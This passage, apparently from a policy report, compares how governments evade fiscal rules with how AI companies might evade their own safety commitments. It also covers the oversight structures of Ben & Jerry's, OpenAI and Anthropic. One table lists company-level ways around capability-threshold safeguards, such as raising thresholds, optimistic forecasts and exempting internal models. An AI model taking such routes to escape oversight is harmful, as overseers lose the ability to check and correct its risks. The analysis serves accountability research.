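These cases are well known because they went wrong. In *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?*, Reuter (2017) looked more systematically at 51 national rules in 20 EU countries from 1995 to 2015. He turned each legal text into a formula, applied it to European statistics, and recorded whether the country had complied each year. Countries complied in 51 per cent of the 316 observations.

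Governments kept debt rules in 88 per cent of years, compared with 45 per cent for spending rules and 35 per cent for rules on the budget balance. Reuter then estimated how the chance of compliance varied with each feature of a rule, holding the other features and the country's circumstances constant. The second column of results uses only differences within the same country.

| Feature of the rule | Change in the chance of compliance (percentage points) | Within the same country |
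|---|---|---|
| The limit applies to a stock, such as debt, and not to a yearly flow | +69 | +52 |
| It covers 10 points more of government finances | +6 | +9 |
| More independent monitoring (one step of a three-step scale) | +17 | +18, not significant |
| Somebody must give a warning during the year if a breach is likely | +29 | +24, weakly significant |
| More independent enforcement (one step of a three-step scale) | +47 | +27 |
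| Higher legal status (one step of a four-step scale) | −26 | −23 |

The success of debt rules is less impressive than it looks, because debt changes slowly and a country that starts well below its limit will probably stay there for years. On average, stocks such as debt were 6.7 per cent of GDP away from their limits, while yearly flows were only 1.9 per cent away. Nine of the eleven debt rules were in former communist countries, many of which had little debt.

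The effect of warnings is easier to believe, because Reuter found evidence of how they might work. A government that learns of a problem in June can still act before December. In years when the budget turned out worse than forecast, 61 per cent of the cases in which the country still complied had a system for real-time warnings, compared with only 32 per cent of the cases in which it did not comply.

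Automatic sanctions and corrections had no detectable effect on compliance once Reuter allowed for other features. In the raw figures, governments complied in 61 per cent of years if the rule had such a mechanism, and in 43 per cent if it set out no consequences. Reuter suspects that governments did not apply the sanctions consistently. The ministers' decision to set two fines at zero in 2016 would fit that explanation.

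The most surprising result is that rules with higher legal status have lower compliance when Reuter compares rules with similar monitors. His scale of legal status runs from a political commitment through a coalition agreement and an ordinary law to the constitution. In the raw figures, the top three hardly differ, with compliance of 56 per cent for coalition agreements, 51 for laws and 53 for constitutional rules. But rules with higher status also tend to have more independent monitors, which should have raised their compliance. Reuter's method assumes that each step on the scale has the same effect, which is doubtful because political commitments had the lowest raw compliance, at 43 per cent.

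Reuter suggests that parties may be more willing to respect a limit they have just negotiated in their own coalition agreement than one their predecessors put into law. If he is right, putting a limit into law does little to make successors comply. That would strengthen the case, suggested by Vanberg's experiment, for having new leaders renew a promise in their own name.

However, all twelve rules in Reuter's list that began before 2008 and rested on a coalition agreement or political commitment had ended by 2011. Of the ten laws from the same years, seven had ended by 2013. Governments replaced some rules with stricter ones, as Germany did when it adopted the debt brake in place of its old borrowing rule. Sweden, by contrast, cut its target from a surplus of 2 per cent of GDP to 1 per cent when it moved the target into law. Reuter treats each revised rule as a new one, so a government that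 replaces a limit just before it would have breached it counts as having complied. Governments may keep promises they wrote themselves partly because those promises end before they become hard to keep.

Reuter also tested whether compliance was lower once the parties that introduced a rule had been replaced in government. It was 4 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error rules out a fall of much more than 12 points. Compliance did not clearly decline as rules got older either, though the estimate is too rough to exclude a gradual loss. This fits badly with the ownership explanation. The two results could be reconciled if successors who dislike a rule repeal it, and those who keep it treat it much as its makers did.

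Countries were about 9 percentage points less likely to comply in years with a national election, when governments are tempted to spend to win votes. Unexpected changes in economic growth had no significant effect on compliance, which suggests that bad luck explains fewer breaches than governments tend to claim. However, the EU's deficit rule was clearly harder to keep in the slump after 2008. Many national rules adjust for the business cycle, which may explain the difference.

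None of these figures shows that adding a monitor to a rule would raise compliance by the stated amount. A rule's features seldom change from year to year, so 316 observations of 51 rules contain much less independent information than their number suggests. Posen's objection to the central bank studies also applies here, because voters who care about public debt may choose both careful politicians and strict monitors. Most of the results hold when comparing years within the same country, but a country may want both lower deficits and new watchdogs just after a debt crisis.

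The EU's current fiscal rules try to let each government shape its own plan while keeping the commitment in place when governments change. Since 2024, each country has written a plan for its spending over four or five years, and the European Fiscal Board's *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026) describes these plans as national commitment devices. A new government may submit a revised plan, but the revision generally may not reduce the total fiscal effort. An AI company could similarly let a new chief executive rewrite its safety framework, provided the level of protection does not fall. Someone would then have to judge whether two differently worded frameworks protect equally well, which is much harder than comparing two budgets.

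### Whether a broken rule still restrains anyone

A fiscal limit may still restrain governments that break it half the time. *National numerical fiscal rules* (Reuter, 2015), an earlier study of 23 rules in 11 EU countries from 1994 to 2012, again found compliance in about half of the years. But after a breach, the budget tended to move back towards the limit. Reuter concludes that the limit serves as a benchmark for policymakers and the public even when the government misses it.

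Budgets would partly recover without any rule, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one. Lehtimäki and Kraemer (2026) estimate in *The EU fiscal framework and national fiscal rules* that, other things equal, about a third of an unusual deficit disappears within a year. Reuter's evidence that behaviour changed when a rule was introduced is therefore more persuasive than budgets' movement back towards the limit.

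Lehtimäki and Kraemer studied 28 countries from 1990 to 2021. Being bound by the Stability and Growth Pact was associated with an extra year-on-year improvement in the budget balance of about 0.7 per cent of GDP. Over ten-year periods, the extra improvement was only about 0.2 per cent a year. National rules on the budget balance had almost no measurable effect. Limits on debt helped when they applied to central government, but limits on regional spending were associated with worse budgets for the country as a whole. Lehtimäki and Kraemer suspect that central governments offset the regional limits by sending the regions more money or spending more themselves.

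Every EU member has been bound by the pact since 1997 or since it joined, so the pact's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other parts of membership, such as EU funds and access to the single market. The estimate for the pact may include some of those effects.

Posen's objection also applies to nearly all this research, because the countries that choose strict rules may be prudent ones that would have had low deficits anyway. In 2018, Friedrich Heinemann and two co-authors combined the results of 30 studies and found evidence for the objection. Fiscal rules seemed to restrain governments, but the effect was considerably weaker in studies that took more care to separate cause from effect.

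López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou tried to meet the objection with data on 27 EU countries. Reasoning that policies spread across borders, they used compliance in similar neighbouring countries to predict whether a government would comply, then examined only the predicted part of compliance. They also compared countries that started complying at different times. Governments that kept to the balance rule had better budgets afterwards, but those that met all the EU's rules did no better than those that met this one. Countries with a balance rule in their constitutions did no better either, nor did those with stronger monitoring or tougher consequences on paper.

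This supports Reuter's doubts about constitutional status, though only four countries in the sample changed their constitutions during the period. It is less consistent with his results on monitoring. The main finding is partly true by definition, since a government can hardly meet a limit on its deficit without improving its budget. Neighbours often have the same booms and slumps, which could affect both their compliance and budgets.

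Together, the studies suggest that fiscal rules restrain governments somewhat, but less than a simple comparison of countries implies. The evidence that any particular design works is even weaker. It is strongest for independent warnings, because there is some evidence of how they work as well as of their effect.

### Fiscal councils and automatic corrections

Such warnings usually come from a fiscal council, an independent public body that checks official forecasts and reports whether the government is keeping its fiscal rules. In the EU's compliance data up to 2021, countries that had a council before 2011 complied about 20 percentage points more often than countries that set one up later. As with strict rules, the countries that set up councils early may simply have been more careful with money.

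In 2012, 22 EU countries signed the Fiscal Compact. Each promised a national law under which a significant deviation from its budget target would automatically start a correction, so that politicians would not decide whether to act. Most governments then tied the trigger to a formal decision by the EU institutions, which those institutions hardly ever made. Only Belgium, Bulgaria and France tied it to the findings of their own fiscal council.

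Larch and colleagues surveyed the councils and found only four times a council had called for a correction after a breach. The first was in France in May 2014. The government was supposed to include extra measures in its next budget, but it instead passed a new multi-year budget law with higher deficit targets, less than two years after the previous one. François Hollande was president when both laws passed. Slovakia's government ignored a similar call in 2016. Corrections began in Estonia and Slovakia in late 2019, but the pandemic stopped them within months.

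Compliance with the Compact's central rule stayed at around 50 per cent. Four countries, Denmark, Germany, Ireland and Spain, allowed a forecast to trigger a correction before a breach occurred. They complied in 61 per cent of years from 2013 to 2019, compared with 46 to 51 per cent in the other groups of countries. But they also had faster growth than most and more effective governments, so with only four countries it is impossible to say how much the early trigger contributed. The Compact in effect ended with the EU's 2024 reform (Larch, Jankovics and Busse, *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*), so this attempt at a permanent mechanism lasted about twelve years.

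The evidence on publicity is mixed. Larch and colleagues found that countries whose fiscal councils appeared often in the news tended to comply more, but the relationship reversed in their second statistical test. Reuter found no link between media attention to a rule and compliance with it.

Publicity can matter a great deal when lenders are paying attention. In September 2022, Liz Truss's new British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's fiscal council. Government borrowing costs jumped, the Bank of England had to intervene in the bond market, and Truss announced her resignation within a month. Investors were reacting to the tax cuts as well as the missing forecast, but leaving out the council made the plans look worse.

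A successor can also disable a fiscal council. Hungary set one up in 2009, and it criticised the budget plans of the government Viktor Orbán formed in 2010. By the end of that year, Orbán's majority had removed the funding for the council's staff and replaced its members. The council's legal independence did not protect it, because parliament controlled its budget.

EU governments still give these bodies little formal power, and the European Fiscal Board (2025) complained of their limited role under the new rules. It also found that many governments spent unexpected revenue in 2024 when they could have reduced their deficits. Supervision had lapsed while officials were introducing the new system. A company replacing its safety framework could have a similar gap, with staff no longer applying the old version and not yet ready to apply the new one.

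### The same methods at a capability threshold

Each way of getting around a fiscal rule has a fairly close equivalent for an AI company whose models are approaching a trigger.

| Method | Fiscal case | Equivalent at an AI company | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended enforcement | France and Germany, 2003 | Tests show that a model has reached the trigger, and the board decides not to apply the safeguards | Outsiders receive the results before the board meets |
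| Rewritten target | United States, 1987 | The company raises the threshold as its models approach it | Results for each model under the old threshold as well as the new one |
| Optimistic forecast | Greece, 2009 | The company predicts that its next model will stay below the threshold, so it does not prepare the safeguards | Independent forecasts and tests |
| Escape clause held open | EU, 2020–2023 | The company relaxes a safeguard because of an emergency or a reckless rival, and keeps finding reasons to extend this | An end date, with a new public decision for each extension |
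| Amendment or off-budget fund | Germany, 2022–2025 | The company amends its framework by the proper procedure, or exempts models that it uses only internally | A published list of every model and the rules that apply to it |

The optimistic forecast is probably the hardest to detect at an AI company. Greece had to send its figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which had standard definitions and could eventually challenge the numbers. AI companies largely design their own capability tests, and a model may seem safer than it is because the testers did not try hard enough to bring out what it can do.

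Changes to a promise are easier to spot if somebody keeps the original text. Outsiders could use the tracker's method and judge each model against the main limits in the original promise, ignoring later exceptions. Anthropic's removal in 2026 of its unilateral promise to pause would then count as a departure from the 2023 text, even though the company followed its own amendment procedure. This method would show only that the promise had changed, and deciding whether the change was justified would still require the test for new facts.

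The magnet effect could undermine safety margins. If Anthropic had regarded a model inside the sixfold margin of its 2023 policy as broadly compliant, it might have planned to use up the margin, as governments did with their half a per cent of GDP. A separate, smaller duty that applies as soon as a model enters the margin, such as notifying a regulator, would make it harder to treat the whole margin as available for use.

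Moving back towards a limit after breaching it also helps less when the harm may be irreversible. A government that exceeds its deficit limit one year can cut spending the next, but a company cannot recall model weights that it has published or that someone has stolen.

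## Companies that gave outsiders power to protect a mission: Ben and Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic

Some companies have tried to build their own version of a central bank by giving power to mission guardians, people or bodies that can put the company's stated mission above its investors' wishes. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) found only three companies in which investors put up money for profit while guardians who answer to nobody else decide how much of that profit to give up for the mission: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

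Fried and Reiter leave out Bosch and Patagonia, whose mission-minded owners have no outside investors to overrule. They also leave out Hershey, controlled by a trust, and Novo Nordisk, controlled by a foundation. The trust and the foundation want much the same things as the other shareholders, so a severe conflict is unlikely.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and became known for their progressive politics. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and potential buyers were interested in the company. Unilever, a large consumer goods group, bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual contract to win the deal.

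The new subsidiary had a board of eleven. Unilever filled two of the seats, one of them with the subsidiary's chief executive, whom it also appointed. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one of their number. The contract divided the company's affairs as follows:

- **Unilever and its chief executive** ran finance, operations and everything the contract did not mention.
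- **The independent directors** had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of the board reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.
- **Donations** had to continue for at least ten years, and the board decided who received them.

The merger contract also gave these guardians strong protection on paper by stating that any breach would cause irreparable damage and entitling Ben & Jerry's to a court order preventing it.

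For two decades the arrangement more or less worked. The directors kept their powers through several changes of chief executive at Unilever. They brought out flavours supporting progressive causes, which cost Unilever very little. They may also have won at least one expensive concession. By their account, the subsidiary's chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever dropped the plan after they objected that it would devastate the local economy. The donations continued beyond the ten years in the contract, and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was still receiving about $5 million a year in 2025. There was plenty of tension in private, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

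Open conflict broke out over Israel. The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben and Jerry's ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967. Anuradha Mittal became chair of the board in 2018, and in July 2020 the directors told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. That October the parties to the licence amended it to cover only the State of Israel. Zinger kept selling in the territories, apparently because Israeli law forbids sellers from refusing customers based on where they live.

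In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had not wanted that sentence and issued their own statement to NBC the same day.

Several American states sold their Unilever securities in protest, and an activist investor intervened. In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. The directors sued within a week. A federal judge declined to block the deal because the directors had not shown irreparable harm, even though under the contract any breach would count as irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December.

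In 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had stopped Ben & Jerry's from speaking about Gaza. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. That December the company introduced term limits for directors and removed Mittal as chair. Most of the independent directors have since left, and one of the lawsuits was still running in May 2026.

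### Who broke the Ben & Jerry's agreement

Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and their attempt to end sales in the territories made those sales permanent. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The dispute probably explains only part of that loss, because Unilever had also upset shareholders in January 2022 with a failed £50 billion bid for another company's consumer health business. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

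In court filings, however, the directors argued that the contract gave them the power they had used, and that Unilever broke the contract by overriding them. Fried and Reiter reply that the company's historical mission covered matters such as sustainability, charity and growth hormones in milk, and that its articles called the mission nonpartisan. In 2000, Ben & Jerry's had even agreed to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel.

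The contract allowed the mission to evolve as long as it stayed consistent with its history, but left the meaning of that condition open to dispute. By 2021 the independent directors had changed too. The first ones had sat on the board before the sale, and Mittal and her colleagues were their successors. Letting a body choose its own members protects it from the owner, but leaves the owner and the public without protection if the body's aims change.

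Still, it is hard to say that the new guardians betrayed the original promise. Cohen and Greenfield, who no longer ran the company, publicly supported the decision in 2021. They are fairly close to the imaginary person who favoured a promise at the start and gains nothing from breaking it. If they were right about their own mission, the failure lay mainly with the owner, which found in 2021 that the contract was harder to keep than it had expected when it signed.

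The contract let the guardians forbid a use of the Ben & Jerry's brand, but Unilever still owned the business and could make a deal that bypassed them. An AI company could similarly bypass a safety board's veto over releases by selling or licensing the model to someone else, so a guardian's veto needs to cover transfers as well as releases.

### OpenAI's directors dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to make money for its investors.

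On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fried and Reiter's summary of their paper. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, so they had a strong financial motive as well as loyalty. Altman was back in four days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

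Fried and Reiter count the OpenAI crisis as the second case of double trouble because the directors nearly wiped out the investors, and some of the researchers with the strongest reputations for caution later left to start competing companies. They name Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. Sutskever is an awkward example because he had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the employees' letter demanding his return. Murati stayed until the following September. The crisis plausibly made OpenAI less careful, but people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons.

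It is also unclear whether the directors were protecting the mission. Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently part of the motive. But according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the directors had the power to stop the company but were not told enough to know when to use it.

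The directors' legal authority was never seriously in doubt. Investors and employees had no vote that could reverse the decision, but they got it reversed by threatening to leave the directors in charge of a company with no staff. The employees could have used that power to punish the company for breaking a safety promise, but they used it against the directors.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

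In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it and kept more control than that stake would normally bring:

- It appoints every director of the commercial company and can remove any of them.
- It can veto major transactions.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
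- On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.

These terms come partly from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the restructuring in court. California's attorney general signed a memorandum with OpenAI, and Delaware's attached conditions to her decision not to object. Either could sue if OpenAI tried to take away the Foundation's powers or if the Foundation's directors neglected its charitable purpose, so the structure would be hard to dismantle quietly. An attorney general would find it much harder to make the committee use its veto, because a court is unlikely to decide for itself that a particular model is too dangerous. Voters elect both officials every four years, so the enforcers can also change.

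It is unclear whether the committee would ever say no. Stokel-Walker reports that, under OpenAI's own framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has to overrule a decision already made. The two boards also have largely the same members. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter found that the Foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for such directors not to be dazzled by the prospect of profit. The Foundation also becomes richer as the company does.

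OpenAI has taken some steps against this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

At Anthropic, the outsiders are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whose power over the board would grow until they chose most of its members. Before listing its shares, the company asked shareholders to give a second group, its seven co-founders, collective control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

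Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, four of seven |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the other three directors |
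| A | The public, founders and staff | The remaining 49.9 per cent |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

The offering went ahead on these terms. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November, after the banks had bought all the extra shares available to them.

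Unlike the trust's share, the founders' share has a condition that ends it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in their joint company for a period of 90 days. Until then, issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

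*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trust any authority over the company's daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it would have to do so mainly by choosing directors who will stop them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that clearly gives the board the final word on releasing a dangerous model, a power that OpenAI's safety committee has in writing.

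### Whether investors can still remove the trust

When Anthropic set up the trust, it included an investor override that let a large majority of shareholders remove the mission's guardians or take away their powers. The company called it a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. Reports put the necessary majority at 85 per cent, but Anthropic never published the full terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examined the company's charter as it stood in early October and found no such power. Under the charter, the trust's share could be converted into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret.

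It is unclear whether the 85 per cent rule survived the offering, but a different group can apparently now override the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October filing that the founders can do so if the employees join them.

Outside investors also appear to have lost the power to act alone. If an 85 per cent vote still exists and the founders' share counts towards it, everyone else can reach only 49.9 per cent. Even with the founders' support, a proposal would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 per cent of all Class A votes. The vote may work differently. If it leaves out the founders' share, for instance, investors have kept much more of their old power. Outsiders will find it hard to assess a promise that depends on how the vote works, and Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing a one-page explanation in plain language.

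### Founders leave

The founders' share expires once five of the seven have left. If each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance of that happening is about 1 per cent within five years and 10 per cent within ten. At 15 per cent a year, the rate in the earlier worked example, it is about 33 per cent within five years and 86 per cent within ten. All seven were still there in 2026, about five years after they started the company, so the lower rate looks closer to the truth so far.

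Founders may leave together, though. A group of colleagues who left OpenAI started Anthropic, and a serious quarrel could cause another group departure.

*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes a founders' letter, which says that the share's extra voting power passes to ordinary shareholders once the share expires. Those shareholders could then elect three directors and reject a merger. The trust would still elect the other four directors, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on. On paper, the trustees who guard Anthropic's promises would gain power when the people who made them left, which is the reverse of what happens in most companies. But the trustees would also lose the founders' support, and nobody knows how much of their present influence comes from it.

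### Investors revolt

Shareholders who want to end a pause cannot outvote the founders while the founders agree. But if the seven founders split and no majority forms, the founders' share of the vote copies the Class A result, so public shareholders decide the outcome. The founders might well split over a long and expensive pause. Even then, shareholders would control only three of the seven board seats.

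Amazon and Google, which are among Anthropic's largest outside owners, held 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of its stock after the public offering, none of it with a general vote, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Seven suppliers and partners, including Google, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same time. Their contracts may matter more than their shares, because the contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it falls behind on rent. Zinner adds that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

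Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale. Its contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. At that rate, the new money alone would cover these payments for about a year and a half, not counting wages and other costs. Investors would therefore struggle to end a short pause by withholding money. But Anthropic's total commitments are roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. A pause long enough to cut deeply into sales would force it to turn to the same suppliers and investors again.

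A revolt could also start with the staff, as it did at OpenAI. Many of them own shares, and the listing lets them sell easily and see what their shares are worth every day. The founders have somewhat less at stake than their wealth suggests, because each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, so each would still keep about $4 billion.

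### Trustees are replaced

Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. A majority of them chooses new members after notifying a committee of the board. A one-year term would get the lowest score on the scale that Cukierman and colleagues used for central banks. That score is too harsh here because no outsider decides on reappointment, but all the trustees could still be replaced within a year. The Federal Reserve's 14-year terms make such fast turnover very difficult.

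Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained by October 2026. Four of the five seats had changed hands in about three years, a rate of at least 0.26 changes per seat per year. That is roughly the level that Cukierman and colleagues considered dangerous for central bank governors. Christiano, for example, resigned as a trustee in 2024 to work for the US government, and only later joined the OpenAI Foundation. The reasons for leaving look harmless, but departures for any reason weaken a promise that relies on particular people.

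Lichtenberg lists the other current trustees as former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks chosen for good governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke knows more than almost anyone about defending an independent institution, but it is less obvious which of the four would notice if a company had chosen its safety tests badly.

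A vacancy can weaken guardians as much as a hostile appointment can. In April 2026 the trust chose a fourth director, which gave its appointees a majority of the seven-member board. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned in May, apparently because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty in early October. The trust's appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats for at least four months. According to loops, the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

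### DeepMind and xAI change hands

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. Its founders made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee how Google used the technology. Google never announced who sat on the board, and journalists reported that it met only once. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group.

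One of DeepMind's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman, left in 2019, but Demis Hassabis still led the company when the talks ended, so a change of chief executive does not explain why the promise faded. The founders had the most bargaining power before they signed, and they used it to obtain a board whose members, powers and duties were not public. At the same stage of its sale, Ben & Jerry's secured a contract with named powers and a right to sue, and it kept those terms for about twenty years. The two businesses are very different, but the comparison suggests that sellers should ask for specific powers and a right to enforce them in the sale contract.

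Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and dropped that status the following year. The company merged with his social network X in 2025, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and gained public shareholders when SpaceX listed its shares in June. Musk stayed in control throughout, so xAI's promises depend very heavily on his view of them. New owners matter much less to a safety promise if they cannot replace the person in charge.

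### Whether guardians do too little or too much

Critics usually complain that guardians will be too timid. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that employees paid in shares become "superstakeholders" who care more about profit than about the mission, and that a slide towards profit may be inevitable. OpenAI's staff revolt is good evidence for the claim about employees. Anthropic also fits the note's prediction, because in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause and its trust did not prevent this. But the trustees may have agreed with that decision, and outsiders can't tell whether they agreed or were too timid to object.

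Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but they think the risk of guardians going too far has had too little attention. Investors cannot dismiss guardians, and nobody can write guardians an incentive contract because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity. Guardians may therefore act rashly and harm both the mission and the investors.

I would put more weight on the first complaint than Fried and Reiter do.

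In both examples, the guardians made one bold decision and then lost, at OpenAI within days. Ben & Jerry's directors could not stop Unilever from making a sale without their agreement, and OpenAI's could not keep their staff. Either group might have succeeded with more power or a better explanation of its decision, so the cases can be read as evidence that guardians are reckless or that they are weak.

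The record is also small. Ben & Jerry's had guardians for 25 years under Unilever, OpenAI has had both guardians and investors since 2019, and Anthropic's trust dates from 2023. Together that is about 35 company-years with two open breakdowns, or roughly one every 18 company-years. With only two events, the true rate could easily be three times higher or lower. None of the three companies has yet faced a long, costly pause that its guardians wanted and its investors opposed.

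An investor override is meant to make investors willing to accept guardians. Fried and Reiter expect the override to make Anthropic's trustees more careful, and they expect any future company that installs guardians to copy it. They concede that it leaves the trustees less able to protect the mission. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove.

Lohmann's model of central banks gives less support to an investor override than it seems to, because the government in that model bears the same losses as society. Investors bear the cost of a pause but only a small part of the danger it prevents, so they would step in when a pause became very expensive, whether or not it was justified. Their override would protect against foolish guardians, but it would also block wise ones who asked for a large sacrifice.

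Giving the power to founders and employees, as Anthropic appears to have done, changes this somewhat. They know far more about the models than shareholders do, and some of them joined because of the company's promises. They are also the same kind of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, except that they have a formal vote.

Even a perfectly designed guardian can restrain only its own company. Fried and Reiter warn that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, the others will rush to take the business the guarded ones give up, and society will gain little.

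## How AI companies have kept, revised and dropped their safety commitments

AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, long enough for outsiders to check some of them. The only systematic count covers the promises companies made to the White House that year. The other evidence comes from individual cases, and the best documented is Anthropic's promise to pause.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

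Seven companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included testing new models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks, labeling AI-generated content and publishing what their models could and could not do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each using a phrase from the original text. Three questions concerned model weights: whether the company had security practices for them, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access them. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the phrase described.

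The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. Companies scored lowest by far on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means a company had published too little to earn the point, though it may still have done the work. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security details secret. Some of the low scorers build few models of their own, so they had little to protect. Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. But some questions were easy to pass, such as whether a company advances AI safety research. A point also does not show that the company acted because of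 its promise.

The study also provides little evidence about long-term commitments. The White House promises applied immediately, not after a later trigger. The scoring also stopped three weeks before a new administration took office in January 2025, although the companies' promises stayed formally in place under the new president. Scoring the companies again would show whether they still honour promises made to an administration that has left office.

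### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained fairly detailed instructions for pausing training. If a model passed a test for the next safety level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the next level, training would resume only once the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model was already past that level, staff would lock down the weights at once and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic expected most later changes to the policy to be small.

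Anthropic fell slightly short of its commitments in the policy's first year. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the promised sixfold safety margin. It considered the resulting risk minimal. The new version of the policy allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. That may well be true, but the change also resembles how governments tend to loosen fiscal targets after missing them.

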